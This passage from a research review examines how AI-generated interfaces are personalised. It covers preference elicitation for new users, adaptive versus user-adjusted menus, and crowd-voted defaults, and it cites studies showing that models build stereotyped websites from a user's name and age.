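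The more serious gap is that no participant saw screens the preference model had chosen without the eight answers. Those screens would have reflected only the shared taste of the earlier users. The answers added little in the first test, so shared taste could account for most of the live result too. The study is good evidence that a selector trained on human choices picks better screens than one following written instructions, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from personalization.

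### Other approaches to the cold start

Bose, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in written answers to medical, mathematical and everyday questions (*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, 2026). On their scale, 0 is an answer that ignores the user's preferences and 100 is one written with full knowledge of them. Answers that followed the average user's preferences scored between 72 and 82, depending on the subject, and asking five well-chosen questions raised this to between 77 and 87. The gain was larger than in the interface study, but language models played the users and answered consistently, which real people often don't.

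A system may not need data from earlier users to make a decent first guess. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, asked a language model to estimate, for example, how much a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour, and then corrected the estimate as the person made choices. Across seven datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards, this method predicted first choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than starting with no information. On most of the datasets, the model did nearly as well when it was given only the task and nothing about the person. Its estimates were about as informative as a survey of six to forty people, so they would help a product's first users but matter little later.

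A system can also combine the group view and the individual view, as MOCCA does, by using a group label only as a first guess. *Exploration Space Theory* (2026), a paper on recommending places to visit, lists a technique of this kind called "stereotype initialization", in which the system treats a newcomer as, say, a "Culinary Explorer" until it has better evidence. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) describes a more cautious version, in which a person's known group only changes the odds that they belong to each of several clusters of people with similar tastes. Peng and colleagues could do the same by initially giving more weight to earlier users from the newcomer's country. Whether this would help depends on how much people from the same country differ from one another (see "How much a group label says about one person's preferences").

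### A newcomer unlike anyone in the bank

Peng and colleagues' method can only model a newcomer as a weighted average of earlier users, so its prediction can never be more extreme than the most extreme of them. In the example with two earlier users, the predicted probability of choosing the light screen must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. A newcomer who cannot read light screens, and would never choose one, will still get a prediction of at least 0.3 however many questions they answer. Because the weights always add up to 1, they don't directly show when nobody in the bank is a good match.

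The people in these studies were few and similar. The bank held twenty people with some training in design. The twelve newcomers were aged 25 to 32, came from the researchers' own institution, and had all studied or practised interface design. The method has therefore had an easy test, since the newcomers probably resembled the people in the bank more than most users would. Peng and colleagues call for a larger and more diverse group (see "How to test a personalised interface with the people it is for" on how many participants such studies need).

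The method also cannot give users a screen that the underlying model never produces, because it selects from 16 candidates and does not change how the model writes them. When a provider replaces the model, the new screens may look so different that the old judgements are a poor guide to what users prefer.

Some researchers doubt that asking people to choose between two screens is a good way to learn their preferences. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) argue that a designer choosing between two flawed screens, each with its own strengths, cannot say what should change. They also let the 21 professional designers in their study, all from a large technology company, comment on a screen, sketch on it or edit it directly. Other people agreed with the preferences gathered in these ways more often than with those gathered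 from choices. Training on sketches and edits also improved a model's screens more than training on choices did. However, the researchers aimed to improve one model for everyone, and most users are less able than a designer to sketch what they want.

Any question takes up the user's time. *Breaking the Cold-Start Barrier* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, notes that questions interrupt people and that not everyone answers them. Eight comparisons take two or three minutes, which may be acceptable for a program someone uses every day but not for one they open once.

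### What other systems ask of the user

An interface can reduce this effort by learning from how people already use it. Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026) built a health dashboard that a language model rearranges according to what the user likes, dislikes, drags to the top or hovers over with the mouse. Once a user dislikes a measurement, the dashboard never shows it again. Hovering is harder to interpret, because people linger over charts that confuse them as well as charts that interest them. The researchers did not test whether the changes left users better off, and they do not claim that the changes help.

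*ALIGNUI* (Liu, Sra and Xiao, 2026) asks users to state their task and what they care about, such as working quickly or exploring many options. A model then looks up which controls other people preferred for a similar task and goal. The data is 720 choices by 50 people, who tried sliders, colour wheels, buttons with previews and other controls in eight image-editing tasks. Preferences varied with the goal. In an early round with ten people, nine chose a slider for exploring different levels of brightness, but seven chose preset buttons for getting a predictable result. Photoshop offers a slider and a text field for both goals.

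Liu and colleagues then tested the system on six new tasks with 78 people (72 according to the abstract). Participants preferred the controls chosen using the data to those GPT-4o chose alone. But they saw the model's reasons next to each set of controls, so some may have been choosing the better explanation rather than the better controls.

AlignUI requires little from users, who can easily correct it by stating a different goal. But it does not learn individual taste. Two people who ask for efficiency get the same controls, based on what most of the 50 people preferred. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they collected data only from English speakers and that preferences for colours, layouts and controls may differ in other cultures. The system would still give a user in Thailand the majority's choice, without indicating that the majority came from elsewhere.

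Both methods assume that people already have preferences for a system to discover. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that people often form preferences only when they see an alternative. In a preliminary study, ten people reviewed finished screens and, when asked, came up with 332 changes they would like. They did not normally ask for changes because a polished screen looked final, they could not imagine anything better, or they were afraid that a small request would make the model rebuild everything.

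The researchers therefore built a system that puts its questions inside the interface. It may show a rough sketch before the finished screen, leave a slot empty, or put a small mark on a list to show that it could be a board or a calendar instead. Twelve people used it for three tasks each. They acted on 139 of the 330 prompts they saw, or 42%. They said that 63% of the preferences they later rated had come to them when they saw the prompt. Unlike Peng and colleagues' eight questions, these prompts take up attention throughout a task, but users can ignore them, and several participants were glad to have seen options they did not use.

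When people responded to a prompt with a preference, they picked one of the system's suggestions 79% of the time. This fits the idea that suggestions help people discover what they want, but it also means that whoever writes the suggestions strongly influences the answer. Kim and colleagues did not compare their system with one that asked nothing, so their study cannot show whether asking led to better screens. *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a controlled study of generated tools for changing habits, found that repeatedly revising a tool may make the results worse.

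Kim and colleagues also found little sign that people's interface preferences carried over from one task to the next. One participant chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for another. If this is typical, eight answers at the start would soon be out of date, and the system would have to keep asking. But the study had only six pairs of decisions similar enough to compare. Peng and colleagues found more stability, at least in the reasons people gave, perhaps because their study looked at broad qualities such as simplicity and polish across many similar phone screens. General tastes may last, while the choice of a calendar or a list may depend on the task.

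People were more consistent in how they liked to be asked. Those who had welcomed prompts in their first two sessions tended to welcome them in the third. Three participants then used the system for several days, and all three wanted a single profile of how much it should ask them, with sliders to adjust it for particular tasks.

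## The case for one shared interface that users adjust

Supporters of a shared design want one predictable screen that users can change, rather than a system that guesses what users want from a group label or past choices. The screen should meet accessibility standards, for example by having enough contrast and working with software that reads text aloud.

This view draws heavily on universal design, which began in architecture as a way to make buildings work for a wide range of people, including wheelchair users. In *Design for User Empowerment*, Ladner (2015) says that universal design means making options available, and that it is a misconception to think it means a single fixed design for everybody. His example is VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, which lets people choose how fast it speaks. Blind users often prefer the fastest rate, which people who are not used to it find hard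 to understand. Because users set the rate themselves, the phone does not need to work out who is blind.

### Adapting to what a person can do

In *Ability-Based Design*, Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues (2011) say universal design suits door handles better than software, which people use for long periods and in more demanding ways. They want designers to ask "what can you do?" instead of "what can everyone do?" One of their examples is SUPPLE, a program that measures how well someone can point at things on a screen, then rearranges and resizes the controls to suit them.

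SUPPLE does not need the user's age or diagnosis. It can enlarge the buttons for a 25-year-old with a tremor, while a system that relied on the category "elderly" would miss that person. Categories also leave out what Wobbrock and colleagues call situational impairments, such as those caused by gloves, walking, or bright sunlight.

Ability-based design rejects group labels, but it only partly supports the case for one shared interface that users adjust. Wobbrock and colleagues favour automatic adaptation because it moves the work from the user to the system. They cite research showing that at most 60% of people who say they need access technologies use them. Where automatic changes are unwelcome, they would offer options or suggestions instead.

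Ability is also hard to measure. *Characterizing “Motor Ability” for Ability-Based Design* (2024) points out that earlier accounts of the approach never properly defined "ability". A slow click could come from a tremor, an unfamiliar mouse or uncertainty about which button to press, but only the tremor is a good reason to enlarge the buttons.

### Menus that change and menus that people change

Microsoft Office 2000 had menus that adapted to each user. They opened as a short list, added commands the person used, and dropped commands the person stopped using. Users could turn this off or reset it, but they could not see or edit the program's record of their habits.

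In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) tested whether people work faster when the program makes such changes or when they make the changes themselves. They gave 27 students three kinds of menu, each with a separate section at the top for four items. In the static menu, this section held the four items that the task would require most often. The adaptive menu started with the same four but kept replacing them, so that it always showed two frequently used items and two recently used ones. In the adaptable menu, the section was empty until the student moved items into it by clicking arrows.

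The task was a series of 200 menu selections, taken from about four weeks of an administrative assistant's real work in Microsoft Word. The researchers renamed the commands so that experience with Word would not help. "File" became "Cities", for example, and "New" became "Paris". Students went through the series twice with each menu and could customise the adaptable one during the break. The fastest third earned an extra $10. These are the results from the second run:

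| Menu | Seconds, all 27 students | Seconds, the 22 who customised for the task | Students who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 | 302 | 4 |
| Adaptable | 319 | 301 | 15 |
| Adaptive | 332 | 327 | 8 |

The static menu beat the adaptive one, whatever order students used them in. The adaptable menu also beat the adaptive one, except among students who used the adaptable menu first. Those students included four of the five who had not customised it properly. Fifteen students found the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and six complained that it was inconsistent.

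This is good evidence that moving menu items around slows people down, but the static menu was a best case, because the researchers knew in advance which commands the students would need. Few designers know that. Before anyone customised it, the adaptable menu resembled Word's ordinary menus, and students took 411 seconds with it in the first run, compared with 327 for the static one. A poor default can therefore slow users down more than an adaptive menu does. Only four students liked the static menu best, even though no other menu was faster, so most people seem to want some kind of personalisation.

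The times in the table don't include customising, which took an average of 142 seconds. If customising saves time at the rate seen in the first run, where the two menus differed by about 83 seconds, a user recovers that time after about 340 selections, or seven weeks of the assistant's work. That is worthwhile in a word processor but not on a generated page that someone opens once.

Adaptation can also save time when it removes steps. Findlater and McGrenere describe an experiment by Greenberg and Witten in which people found names faster in a telephone directory that shortened the path to the names they looked up most.

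### Changing a screen by describing the change

Settings menus offer only the changes that designers thought of. A language model can remove this limit by letting people ask for changes in their own words. *MorphGUI* (Calò, Sillano and De Russis, 2026) describes a calendar, built at the Politecnico di Torino, that users can change this way. They select part or all of the calendar, then fill in two boxes, "What it should do" and "How it should appear". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrites the code, and users can restore the previous version with a button.

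Eighteen people each tried to make the calendar match a picture, first of a simple design and then of a more complex one. They could generate up to ten versions of each design. The researchers scored how closely the results matched the pictures in layout, position of elements, colours, navigation and how events appeared. The average score was 74.7% for the simple design and 70.2% for the complex one.

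People spent an average of 17 minutes on the simple design and 14 on the complex one, probably because they had learned how to phrase their requests. They put almost as many instructions about appearance in the wrong box as in the right one (7.7 and 8.1 per person), because "make the buttons round" sounds like a request about what the calendar should do. Many wanted example requests to copy. Participants gave the system 68 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, a score Calò and colleagues consider acceptable.

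So people without programming skills can make substantial changes this way, though not quickly or exactly. Half of the participants worked in technology and none were over 60, so the study provides little evidence about the people who find software hardest to use. It also did not compare the system with an ordinary settings menu. Participants had a picture to copy, so they did not have to think of a change themselves. Kim and colleagues found that people seldom think of changes when a screen already looks finished.

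### Keeping generated screens consistent

A shared default is harder to provide when a model writes each screen from scratch, because a designer cannot check screens that do not exist yet. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. It is an add-on for Figma, a widely used design program. It starts from a few finished screens of an app, writes four versions of a style guide, and uses them to generate eight candidates for a new screen. The designer picks one and edits it. GUIDE then keeps the style guide behind that candidate, revises it to reflect the edits, and adds the finished screen to its examples.

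GUIDE also scores how well a new screen x fits the examples:

score(x) = α × cos(g(x), z) − c

Here, g(x) is a list of numbers that represents the screen's visual style, and z is the average of such lists for the example screens. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, and α and c only rescale the result. The designer's choices can also move z towards the screens they pick and away from the ones they reject. Once the app is in use, GUIDE generates eight versions of each screen and shows the user the one with the highest score.

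Twelve people with design experience each used GUIDE on two apps, making four screens for each. They then compared new screens from their adjusted system with screens from the original system, without knowing which was which. They chose the adjusted system's screen as the better fit for the app's style in 61.5% of comparisons. Eight favoured their adjusted system overall, three chose each equally often and one favoured the original. The original system already had the example screens and a style guide, so this modest gain came from the designers' choices and edits.

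GUIDE makes a designer's style more likely without enforcing any rules. Lee and colleagues point out that how well a screen fits an app's style is separate from how polished and usable it is. No end users took part in the study. The scoring model is given only pictures of screens, so it cannot detect when a button lacks the hidden label a screen reader needs. A provider would have to check accessibility separately.

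### Most people leave the default alone

The most practical objection to a shared interface that users adjust is that people rarely change their settings. Findlater and McGrenere cite a 1991 study by Mackay that found users of the UNIX operating system customised very little, because it took time, was difficult or did not interest them. In Findlater and McGrenere's own experiment, three students customised nothing and two seemed to misunderstand the process, even though they had instructions, one-click controls and a chance to earn money. In a more recent experiment, some participants kept the model's first design (see "What models assume from a user's age, gender or profession").

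The people who would benefit most from a change may be the least likely to make it. For example, someone who cannot read small type may have to find the type-size setting in a menu written in small type. Calò and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Sundar and Marathe, in which less tech-savvy people disliked an interface when asked to customise it but liked one that was already personalised. People who were comfortable with technology preferred to customise it themselves.

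Supporters of the shared view reply that customising is often needlessly difficult. In a field study that Findlater and McGrenere describe, most participants built their own version of Word's menus when it was easy to do so. When asked, 65% preferred this approach and 15% preferred Microsoft's adaptive menus. But their own menus contained only the functions they wanted, so they may have liked the shorter lists as much as having control over them.

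Showing users a menu with useful items at the top might also encourage them to customise, since nearly all the students who failed to customise had not yet seen one. But a follow-up experiment in *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004) found that earlier exposure had no significant effect on willingness to customise, though the experiment had little statistical power to detect one.

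The system can also suggest a change and let the user decide, as Kim and colleagues' prompts did. This brings back some guesswork, because the system has to choose what to suggest. For basic needs, a generated screen could use the text size and contrast the user has already set on their phone.

### Whose taste the default follows

If most people keep the default, whoever sets it decides what most people see. Two of the designers who used GUIDE started with the same learning app and the same generator, but one ended up with a light theme and the other with dark green headers. A user of either version would not know that it reflected one designer's taste.

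With generated screens, the default also depends on the people who rate models. On WebDev Arena, which Arena, the company behind LMArena, launched in December 2024, a visitor requests a web app, two unnamed models build it, and the visitor votes for the better one. Design Arena, a rival site, runs a similar contest between four models at a time. Both turn votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s:

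probability that A beats B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

The formula doesn't include any information about the voter. Suppose 60% of voters always prefer model A's dense pages and 40% always prefer model B's sparse ones. A's strength is then 1.5 times B's, which gives it a 70-point lead on the scale in Design Arena's *Methodology*, 400 × log₁₀(strength). The lead would be the same if all voters shared the same taste and each chose A 60% of the time. As in Google's rater study, the average doesn't show how much people disagree, so a company that picks its default from the ranking would use A in both cases, even though in the first case 40% of people would consistently prefer B.

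These votes can shape models as well as rank them. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (*Interaction-as-a-Judge*, 2026) used 20,160 pairwise preferences from Arena's users to train a model that predicts which of two websites people will prefer. It was right up to 70.2% of the time on newer pairs. They also used a model of this kind to tune a website generator. The data left out ties and anyone who spent less than a minute or more than ten minutes on the websites, so people who had no preference or decided quickly had no influence. LMArena says that its users' votes have already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. It has an interest in saying so, but Chi and colleagues' work shows that training models on these votes is practical.

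The sites give little information about who these voters are. LMArena's *FAQ* mentions AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without giving proportions. One of Design Arena's founders, posting as grace77 in *Launch HN* in August 2025, wrote that its users were mostly developers and designers. That description may be out of date, because Design Arena's *What are you creating today?* page now claims millions of users in more than 190 countries. The number of countries does not show how many voters come from each, or how old they are. Age may matter a good deal, because Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, found that it caused more disagreement about AI models than any other demographic trait it examined, though its study did not cover interface design.

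In early 2025, many WebDev Arena votes were on the site's own sample prompts. Removing the repeats cut the total from 103,096 votes to 61,473, though the ranking hardly changed. Arena later sorted more than 250,000 prompts and found that 29% asked for something modelled on a known product or site, such as a Windows 95 desktop. Other requests included a cryptocurrency tracker and a physics-style simulation. People who test AI models on such requests are unlikely to have the same tastes as everyone who books a doctor's appointment online.

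Supporters of a shared default can accept that it is biased and still argue that its bias is easier to find and correct than bias in personalized interfaces. Everyone gets the same screen, so anyone can test it, and a correction reaches all users at once. When each person sees a different screen, a user cannot easily tell when others are getting a better one.

Correcting the bias requires knowing whose judgements produced it. *TASTE* (2026), a set of judgements of AI-generated graphic design, shows that this is possible on a small scale. It gives the specialities and years of experience of its ten designers, who were in the United States, Portugal, Italy, France, Spain, Pakistan, Armenia and Jordan. With such details about a much larger group of voters, a provider could check whether the winning design also wins among older people or in each country. It could then choose a default that few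 people find hard to use, even if another design has slightly more votes.

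## How much a group label says about one person's preferences

The group view depends on averages. Most of the Thai students who tried MOCCA's paper parts chose many colours, but a system that used that average to design a screen for one Thai user could get it wrong. How often this would happen depends on the relative size of two kinds of variation. Between-group variation is the difference between group averages, and within-group variation is the difference among members of the same group. A label is informative when most of the variation is between groups.

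The ecological fallacy is inferring a person's traits from a group average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), a study of people who label texts for AI training, gives an example. White annotators may, on average, be more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but that does not mean every white annotator does so.

### A worked example

Suppose a product has two groups of 100 users. In group A, 60 people prefer a dense layout and 40 prefer a sparse one. In group B, the numbers are reversed. If everyone gets the same layout, 100 people get the one they prefer. If the system gives group A the dense layout and group B the sparse one, 120 people get the layout they prefer and 80 do not.

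We can work out how much of the variation the label explains by scoring a preference for the dense layout as 1 and for the sparse one as 0. The overall average is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the total variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The group averages are 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 away from 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01.

share explained by the label = 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 4%

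The other 96% of the variation is within the groups. Still, using a label that explains 4% increases the number of satisfied users by a fifth. Among a million users, 100,000 more would get a first screen they like, with almost no extra work if the system already knows the label. This is a fair argument for using a label during a cold start.

Letting people switch between the two layouts could help more than the group label does. If everyone starts with the same layout and a fifth of those who dislike it switch, 120 people end up satisfied, as many as with the label. If half of them switch, the total is 150. It rises to 160 if the label also determines which layout each person starts with. But people often leave defaults alone, so even a fifth may be optimistic.

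Averages can also make a label look more informative than it is. If each group works in ten offices, and every office has the same split as its group, the label predicts each office's average perfectly, with a correlation of 1. But its correlation with one person's preference is only 0.2, the square root of 4%.

### Models that get the difference wrong

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the split is 90 to 10 in group A and 10 to 90 in group B. Its choices are the same as before and suit the same 120 people, but the learned split predicts that they will suit 180. Its estimated chance of a mistake is 10% for each user, when the actual chance is 40%.

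Overconfidence matters when the system decides whether to ask the user. If a question is a quarter as annoying as the wrong layout, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 25%. An overconfident model would skip the question in cases where accurate figures would lead it to ask, and it would be just as unlikely to offer the other layout. Checking which layout it picks for each group would not reveal the problem.

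A model that has the two groups' preferences backwards gives group A the sparse layout and group B the dense one. This pleases only 80 people, while tossing a coin for each user would please about 100.

Models do make both mistakes when they answer surveys. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models demographic descriptions of real people and asked them to answer as those people. Americans' political leanings explained about 1.5% of the variation in their real confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. In the layout example, the label would explain 64% of the variation if the split were 90 to 10. When asked to choose which group a product or message should target, the models picked the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases, and larger models were no better.

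By contrast, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that models made groups look more alike than they are, and flattened or reversed some differences in attitudes. The results may differ because these models were also given eight of each person's earlier answers, while Chen and colleagues' models were given only a demographic description. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports a similar contrast within a single study. Five of seven models exaggerated the differences between groups when given a short profile, but only two did so when the information came from a conversation. If this explanation is right, exaggeration is most likely during a cold start, when the model may have only a group label.

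A model can rank countries backwards because of how the answer scale is numbered. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compared a small open model's answers with European Social Survey data from 30 countries. The model ranked the countries backwards on 11 of 42 questions. On ten of these, a higher number meant less of whatever the question asked about. Naming the ends of the scale in words largely removed the reversals. The model's associations with each country may therefore have been roughly right even when its answers were backwards.

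### The dispute over national averages

MOCCA used Hofstede's national scores to choose settings for individuals. In *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and their Consequences* (2002), McSweeney challenged the assumptions behind those scores and doubted that national cultures systematically cause people's behaviour.

Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, agreed that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but called them "better than nothing" because researchers seldom have data on any others. He regarded his reliance on IBM employees as a strength, since people in one company are unusually well matched across countries. He had also put some of the questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who worked outside IBM, and found the same major national differences. By 2001, he had counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and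 other measures. The title reflects his view that the dimensions are constructs, which researchers should drop if they stop helping to explain and predict behaviour.

In *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, McSweeney (2010) tested a case study that Hofstede had used to show that his scores had predictive power, and found that they had none in that case.

The argument matters less for interfaces because Hofstede's correlations compare countries. Even if all of them hold, they do not show that a country's score fits a particular resident. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) reports that Hofstede himself told other critics the model is suitable only for comparing nations. He calculated that nationality explained 4.2% of the variance in individual survey answers, almost exactly the share in the layout example. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) cites a review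 that put the figure for individualism and collectivism at 1.2%.

Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that had measured values using Hofstede's framework. Differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variation, depending on the dimension, and differences within countries accounted for the rest. The between-country share is far higher than Hofstede's 4.2%, but it probably overstates how well nationality predicts one person's values, because each data point was the average of a sample of people, and averaging hides most of the differences among individuals.

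Occupation, divided into just seven categories, explained about half of the variation in power distance, though it explained less of the variation in masculinity than country did. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. Age and gender explained very little, but the data recorded only each sample's average age and percentage of men, which is a weak way to detect differences between men and women.

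### Predicting one person's judgement

Values are only loosely related to taste in interfaces. Judgements of a specific item, such as whether a message is rude, are somewhat closer to it. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people had judged texts. The recorded information about these people, mostly demographics but sometimes also attitudes and habits, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in their judgements. Similar information explained 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 US presidential election, but it included political attitudes, which are much more closely related to voting than age or gender is.

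Hu and Collier then gave the personal information to language models. The predictions improved modestly on average. GPT-4 became better at predicting judgements of irony but slightly worse at predicting ratings of toxicity. In a separate test on survey questions, persona prompts helped more when the personal information was more strongly related to people's answers. A label that has little to do with a preference therefore cannot help even a better model predict it much.

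In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could teach a model how different groups judge qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They drew the training data from 147,297 judgements by 2,614 people. When the model had already seen other judgements by the same people, knowing their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more. The demographic details helped mainly when someone had a unique combination of them, which let the model use them as an ID. For people the model had never seen, they were almost no use. This suggests that group labels would help little when a system has no data about a user's preferences, although the experiment used one fairly small model and four attributes.

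Surveys of attitudes give similar results. In the European data, five demographic facts together had a typical correlation of 0.21 with people's answers within a country, which again accounts for about 4% of the variation. The language model's simulated answers had a correlation of no more than 0.03. Wang, Shan and Ku found that 15 demographic facts added little to predictions of individual answers once a model had eight earlier answers from the same person. Adding demographic facts also reduced privacy. In one survey, the eight answers alone could single out 18% of people, and adding four demographic facts raised this to 90%.

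A wrong label may hurt more than a correct one helps. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model predicted where people would go next. Correct demographic details raised its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while details shuffled among people lowered it by 4.8 points. If those figures applied to a system that guesses labels from names or hobbies, about 89% of its guesses would have to be right to avoid lowering accuracy overall.

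Taste may be harder to predict from demographics than political or moral views are. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), demographics generally helped models predict people's beliefs but added little for sports and entertainment, where people's earlier statements still helped. Research on visual taste is mixed. *On the Role of Individual Differences* (2025) reports that image ratings in two datasets barely differed by gender and differed somewhat more by education.

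A country label is useful for some visual features and not for others. For *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) collected 401,403 ratings of simple shapes, colours and sounds from 4,835 people in ten countries. Average ratings of rectangles were very similar everywhere, with a typical correlation of 0.84 between countries, and squares were the favourite. But Japanese participants liked straight lines, which were the least popular kind of line in France. A designer could use the same panel shapes in all ten countries, but would have more reason to use different lines in Japan and France. These are national averages, so they do not show how many French people like straight lines.

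### Taste and need

Group labels predict needs better than tastes. A taste is a preference for one usable design over another, while a need is something a person must have to use the screen at all, or to use it without difficulty. Someone who reads only Arabic needs Arabic text that runs from right to left. If 98 of 100 people in one group need a feature and only 2 of 100 in another do, the label explains 92% of the variation, by the same calculation as before. Taras and colleagues criticize national averages but accept that country may be the best available stand-in for language and customs.

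Some mistakes about needs are also worse than others. Large type may mean some extra scrolling for a person with good eyesight, but small type can make a page useless to someone who cannot read it. If the second mistake is ten times as bad as the first, large type is the better default when more than one person in eleven needs it. It can therefore be the right default for an older group even if most of its members see well.

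Measuring the need directly is better still. The language of a request is usually better evidence of what someone can read than their nationality, and the text size they set on their phone is better evidence than their age. A rule based on age is a reasonable fallback when the system has no such information, provided users can easily override it.

Some features involve both taste and need. One person may find a dense layout ugly, while another cannot reliably hit its small buttons. Studies of taste can miss people with such needs. Reinecke and Gajos, for example, excluded anyone without normal or corrected vision, so their finding that people over 50 like slightly more complex pages does not apply to those who struggle to read them.

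### The missing data on interfaces

To find out how well group labels predict taste in interfaces, researchers would need people from several groups to judge the same generated screens. They would also need people to judge some screens twice, so that they don't mistake random choices for taste.

Researchers could then predict each person's choices on new screens in three ways: from what everyone else prefers, from what other members of the person's group prefer, and from the person's own earlier choices. If the group's preferences predict hardly better than everyone's, the label is not worth using. Researchers could also repeat the test with the labels shuffled among people. If the predictions are just as good, the label gave no information. They would have to test features such as colour, density and menus separately, because a label may help predict preferences for one and not another.

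Little data of this kind exists. Peng and colleagues had people judge the same generated screens and found low agreement, with an alpha of 0.25, but twenty participants are too few to compare countries or age groups. Reinecke and Gajos had enough participants and collected every rating twice, but people rated existing websites after seeing them for half a second. Their statistical model also accounted for how generously each person rated pages in general, but not for which pages that person particularly liked, so the variation it explains cannot be cleanly divided between group and individual taste. They released the ratings, which other researchers could use as a starting point.

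## What models assume from a user's age, gender or profession

A model may act on a group label even if the label predicts little about one person's taste, and its information about the group may be accurate or distorted. The Warsaw experiment, with only two screens, was too small to show which. For *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had two models build 800 websites for imaginary users who differed only in name and age.

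### The same request from Emily, 24, and Robert, 71

The researchers wrote two requests. One asked for a simple personal website to show the user's hobbies, skills and activities, without saying what these were. The other asked for an online shop with a basket, customer accounts and payment, without saying what it sold. Each request began with a name and an age, such as Emily, 24, or Robert, 71.

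The 20 personas were five young men, five older men, five young women and five older women. The young personas were 16 to 25 and the older ones 66 to 75, and all had names that were common in the United States when they were born. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two models from 2025, answered each request ten times for each persona, always in a new chat with no stored memory. This is a counterfactual audit, a test that repeats one request, changes only the cue about the user, and compares the outputs (see "How to test a personalised interface with the people it is for").

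Entezami and Endres examined 120 of the personal websites by hand, 15 per group from each model. The table shows how many of each 15 had a given colour or listed a given skill. A site could have several colours.

| Feature | Model | Young men | Older men | Young women | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark blue | GPT-4.1 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Dark blue | DeepSeek | 14 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Green | GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
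| Green | DeepSeek | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Purple | DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Pink | GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Pink | DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Woodworking | GPT-4.1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Woodworking | DeepSeek | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Knitting or crochet | GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Knitting or crochet | DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Web development | GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Web development | DeepSeek | 14 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
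| Web design | GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Every site had the same overall layout, a single scrolling page with a coloured header, but the colours varied. Pink and purple appeared only on women's sites, although pink was so rare that its absence from men's sites could be due to chance. Men received 22 of GPT-4.1's 31 dark blue sites and 29 of DeepSeek's 35. But GPT-4.1 used dark blue almost as often for young women as for young men, so its gender gap comes mostly from the older women.

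The sections on the page varied too. Only ten sites had a photo gallery, nine of them by DeepSeek, and all ten were for older people, although 54 sites listed photography as a skill, with no clear difference between groups. Contact sections appeared on 37 older people's sites, 15 young men's and 6 young women's. A missing contact section probably matters more than an unwelcome colour, because visitors have no obvious way to get in touch.

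Skills were the most uniform part of the sites. DeepSeek listed woodworking only for older men and knitting or crochet only for older women, and it did so for every one of them. The two models listed basic computer skills, such as using email, on 48 of the 60 older people's sites and on none of the younger people's. Among younger people, web development appeared mostly on men's sites, while GPT-4.1 listed web design for women. But GPT-4.1 listed programming about equally often for young men (7 sites) and young women (6).

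The request encouraged some of this guessing by asking for a page about skills it did not name. Entezami and Endres point out, however, that the models could have used neutral placeholder text instead. Most people would probably list their own skills or delete the invented ones, so the experiment is better evidence of what models assume when they lack information than of what ends up on finished websites.

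Models can also vary the tone of their text by the reader's age. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) reports that three models wrote persuasive messages that stressed competence and energy for young targets, and warmth and tradition for old ones. The welcome message in a generated interface could differ in the same way.

### Differences in the code

The code behind the pages also varied with age and gender. On personal sites, GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 77 lines of styling code for older people and 100 for younger ones, which may have made older people's pages plainer. Older people may not want plainer pages, since people over 50 in Reinecke and Gajos's study preferred slightly more complex ones. DeepSeek's personal sites showed no clear difference by age.

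The pattern was reversed for the shops, where DeepSeek wrote more code for older people, averaging 5.7 files instead of 4.1 and 228 lines of JavaScript instead of 178. GPT-4.1's differences were small enough to be due to chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made. DeepSeek also split men's shops into more files than women's (5.5 versus 4.3), while women's had more lines of HTML. The researchers suspect that it more often put the styling inside the HTML file for women, which can make a site harder to maintain.

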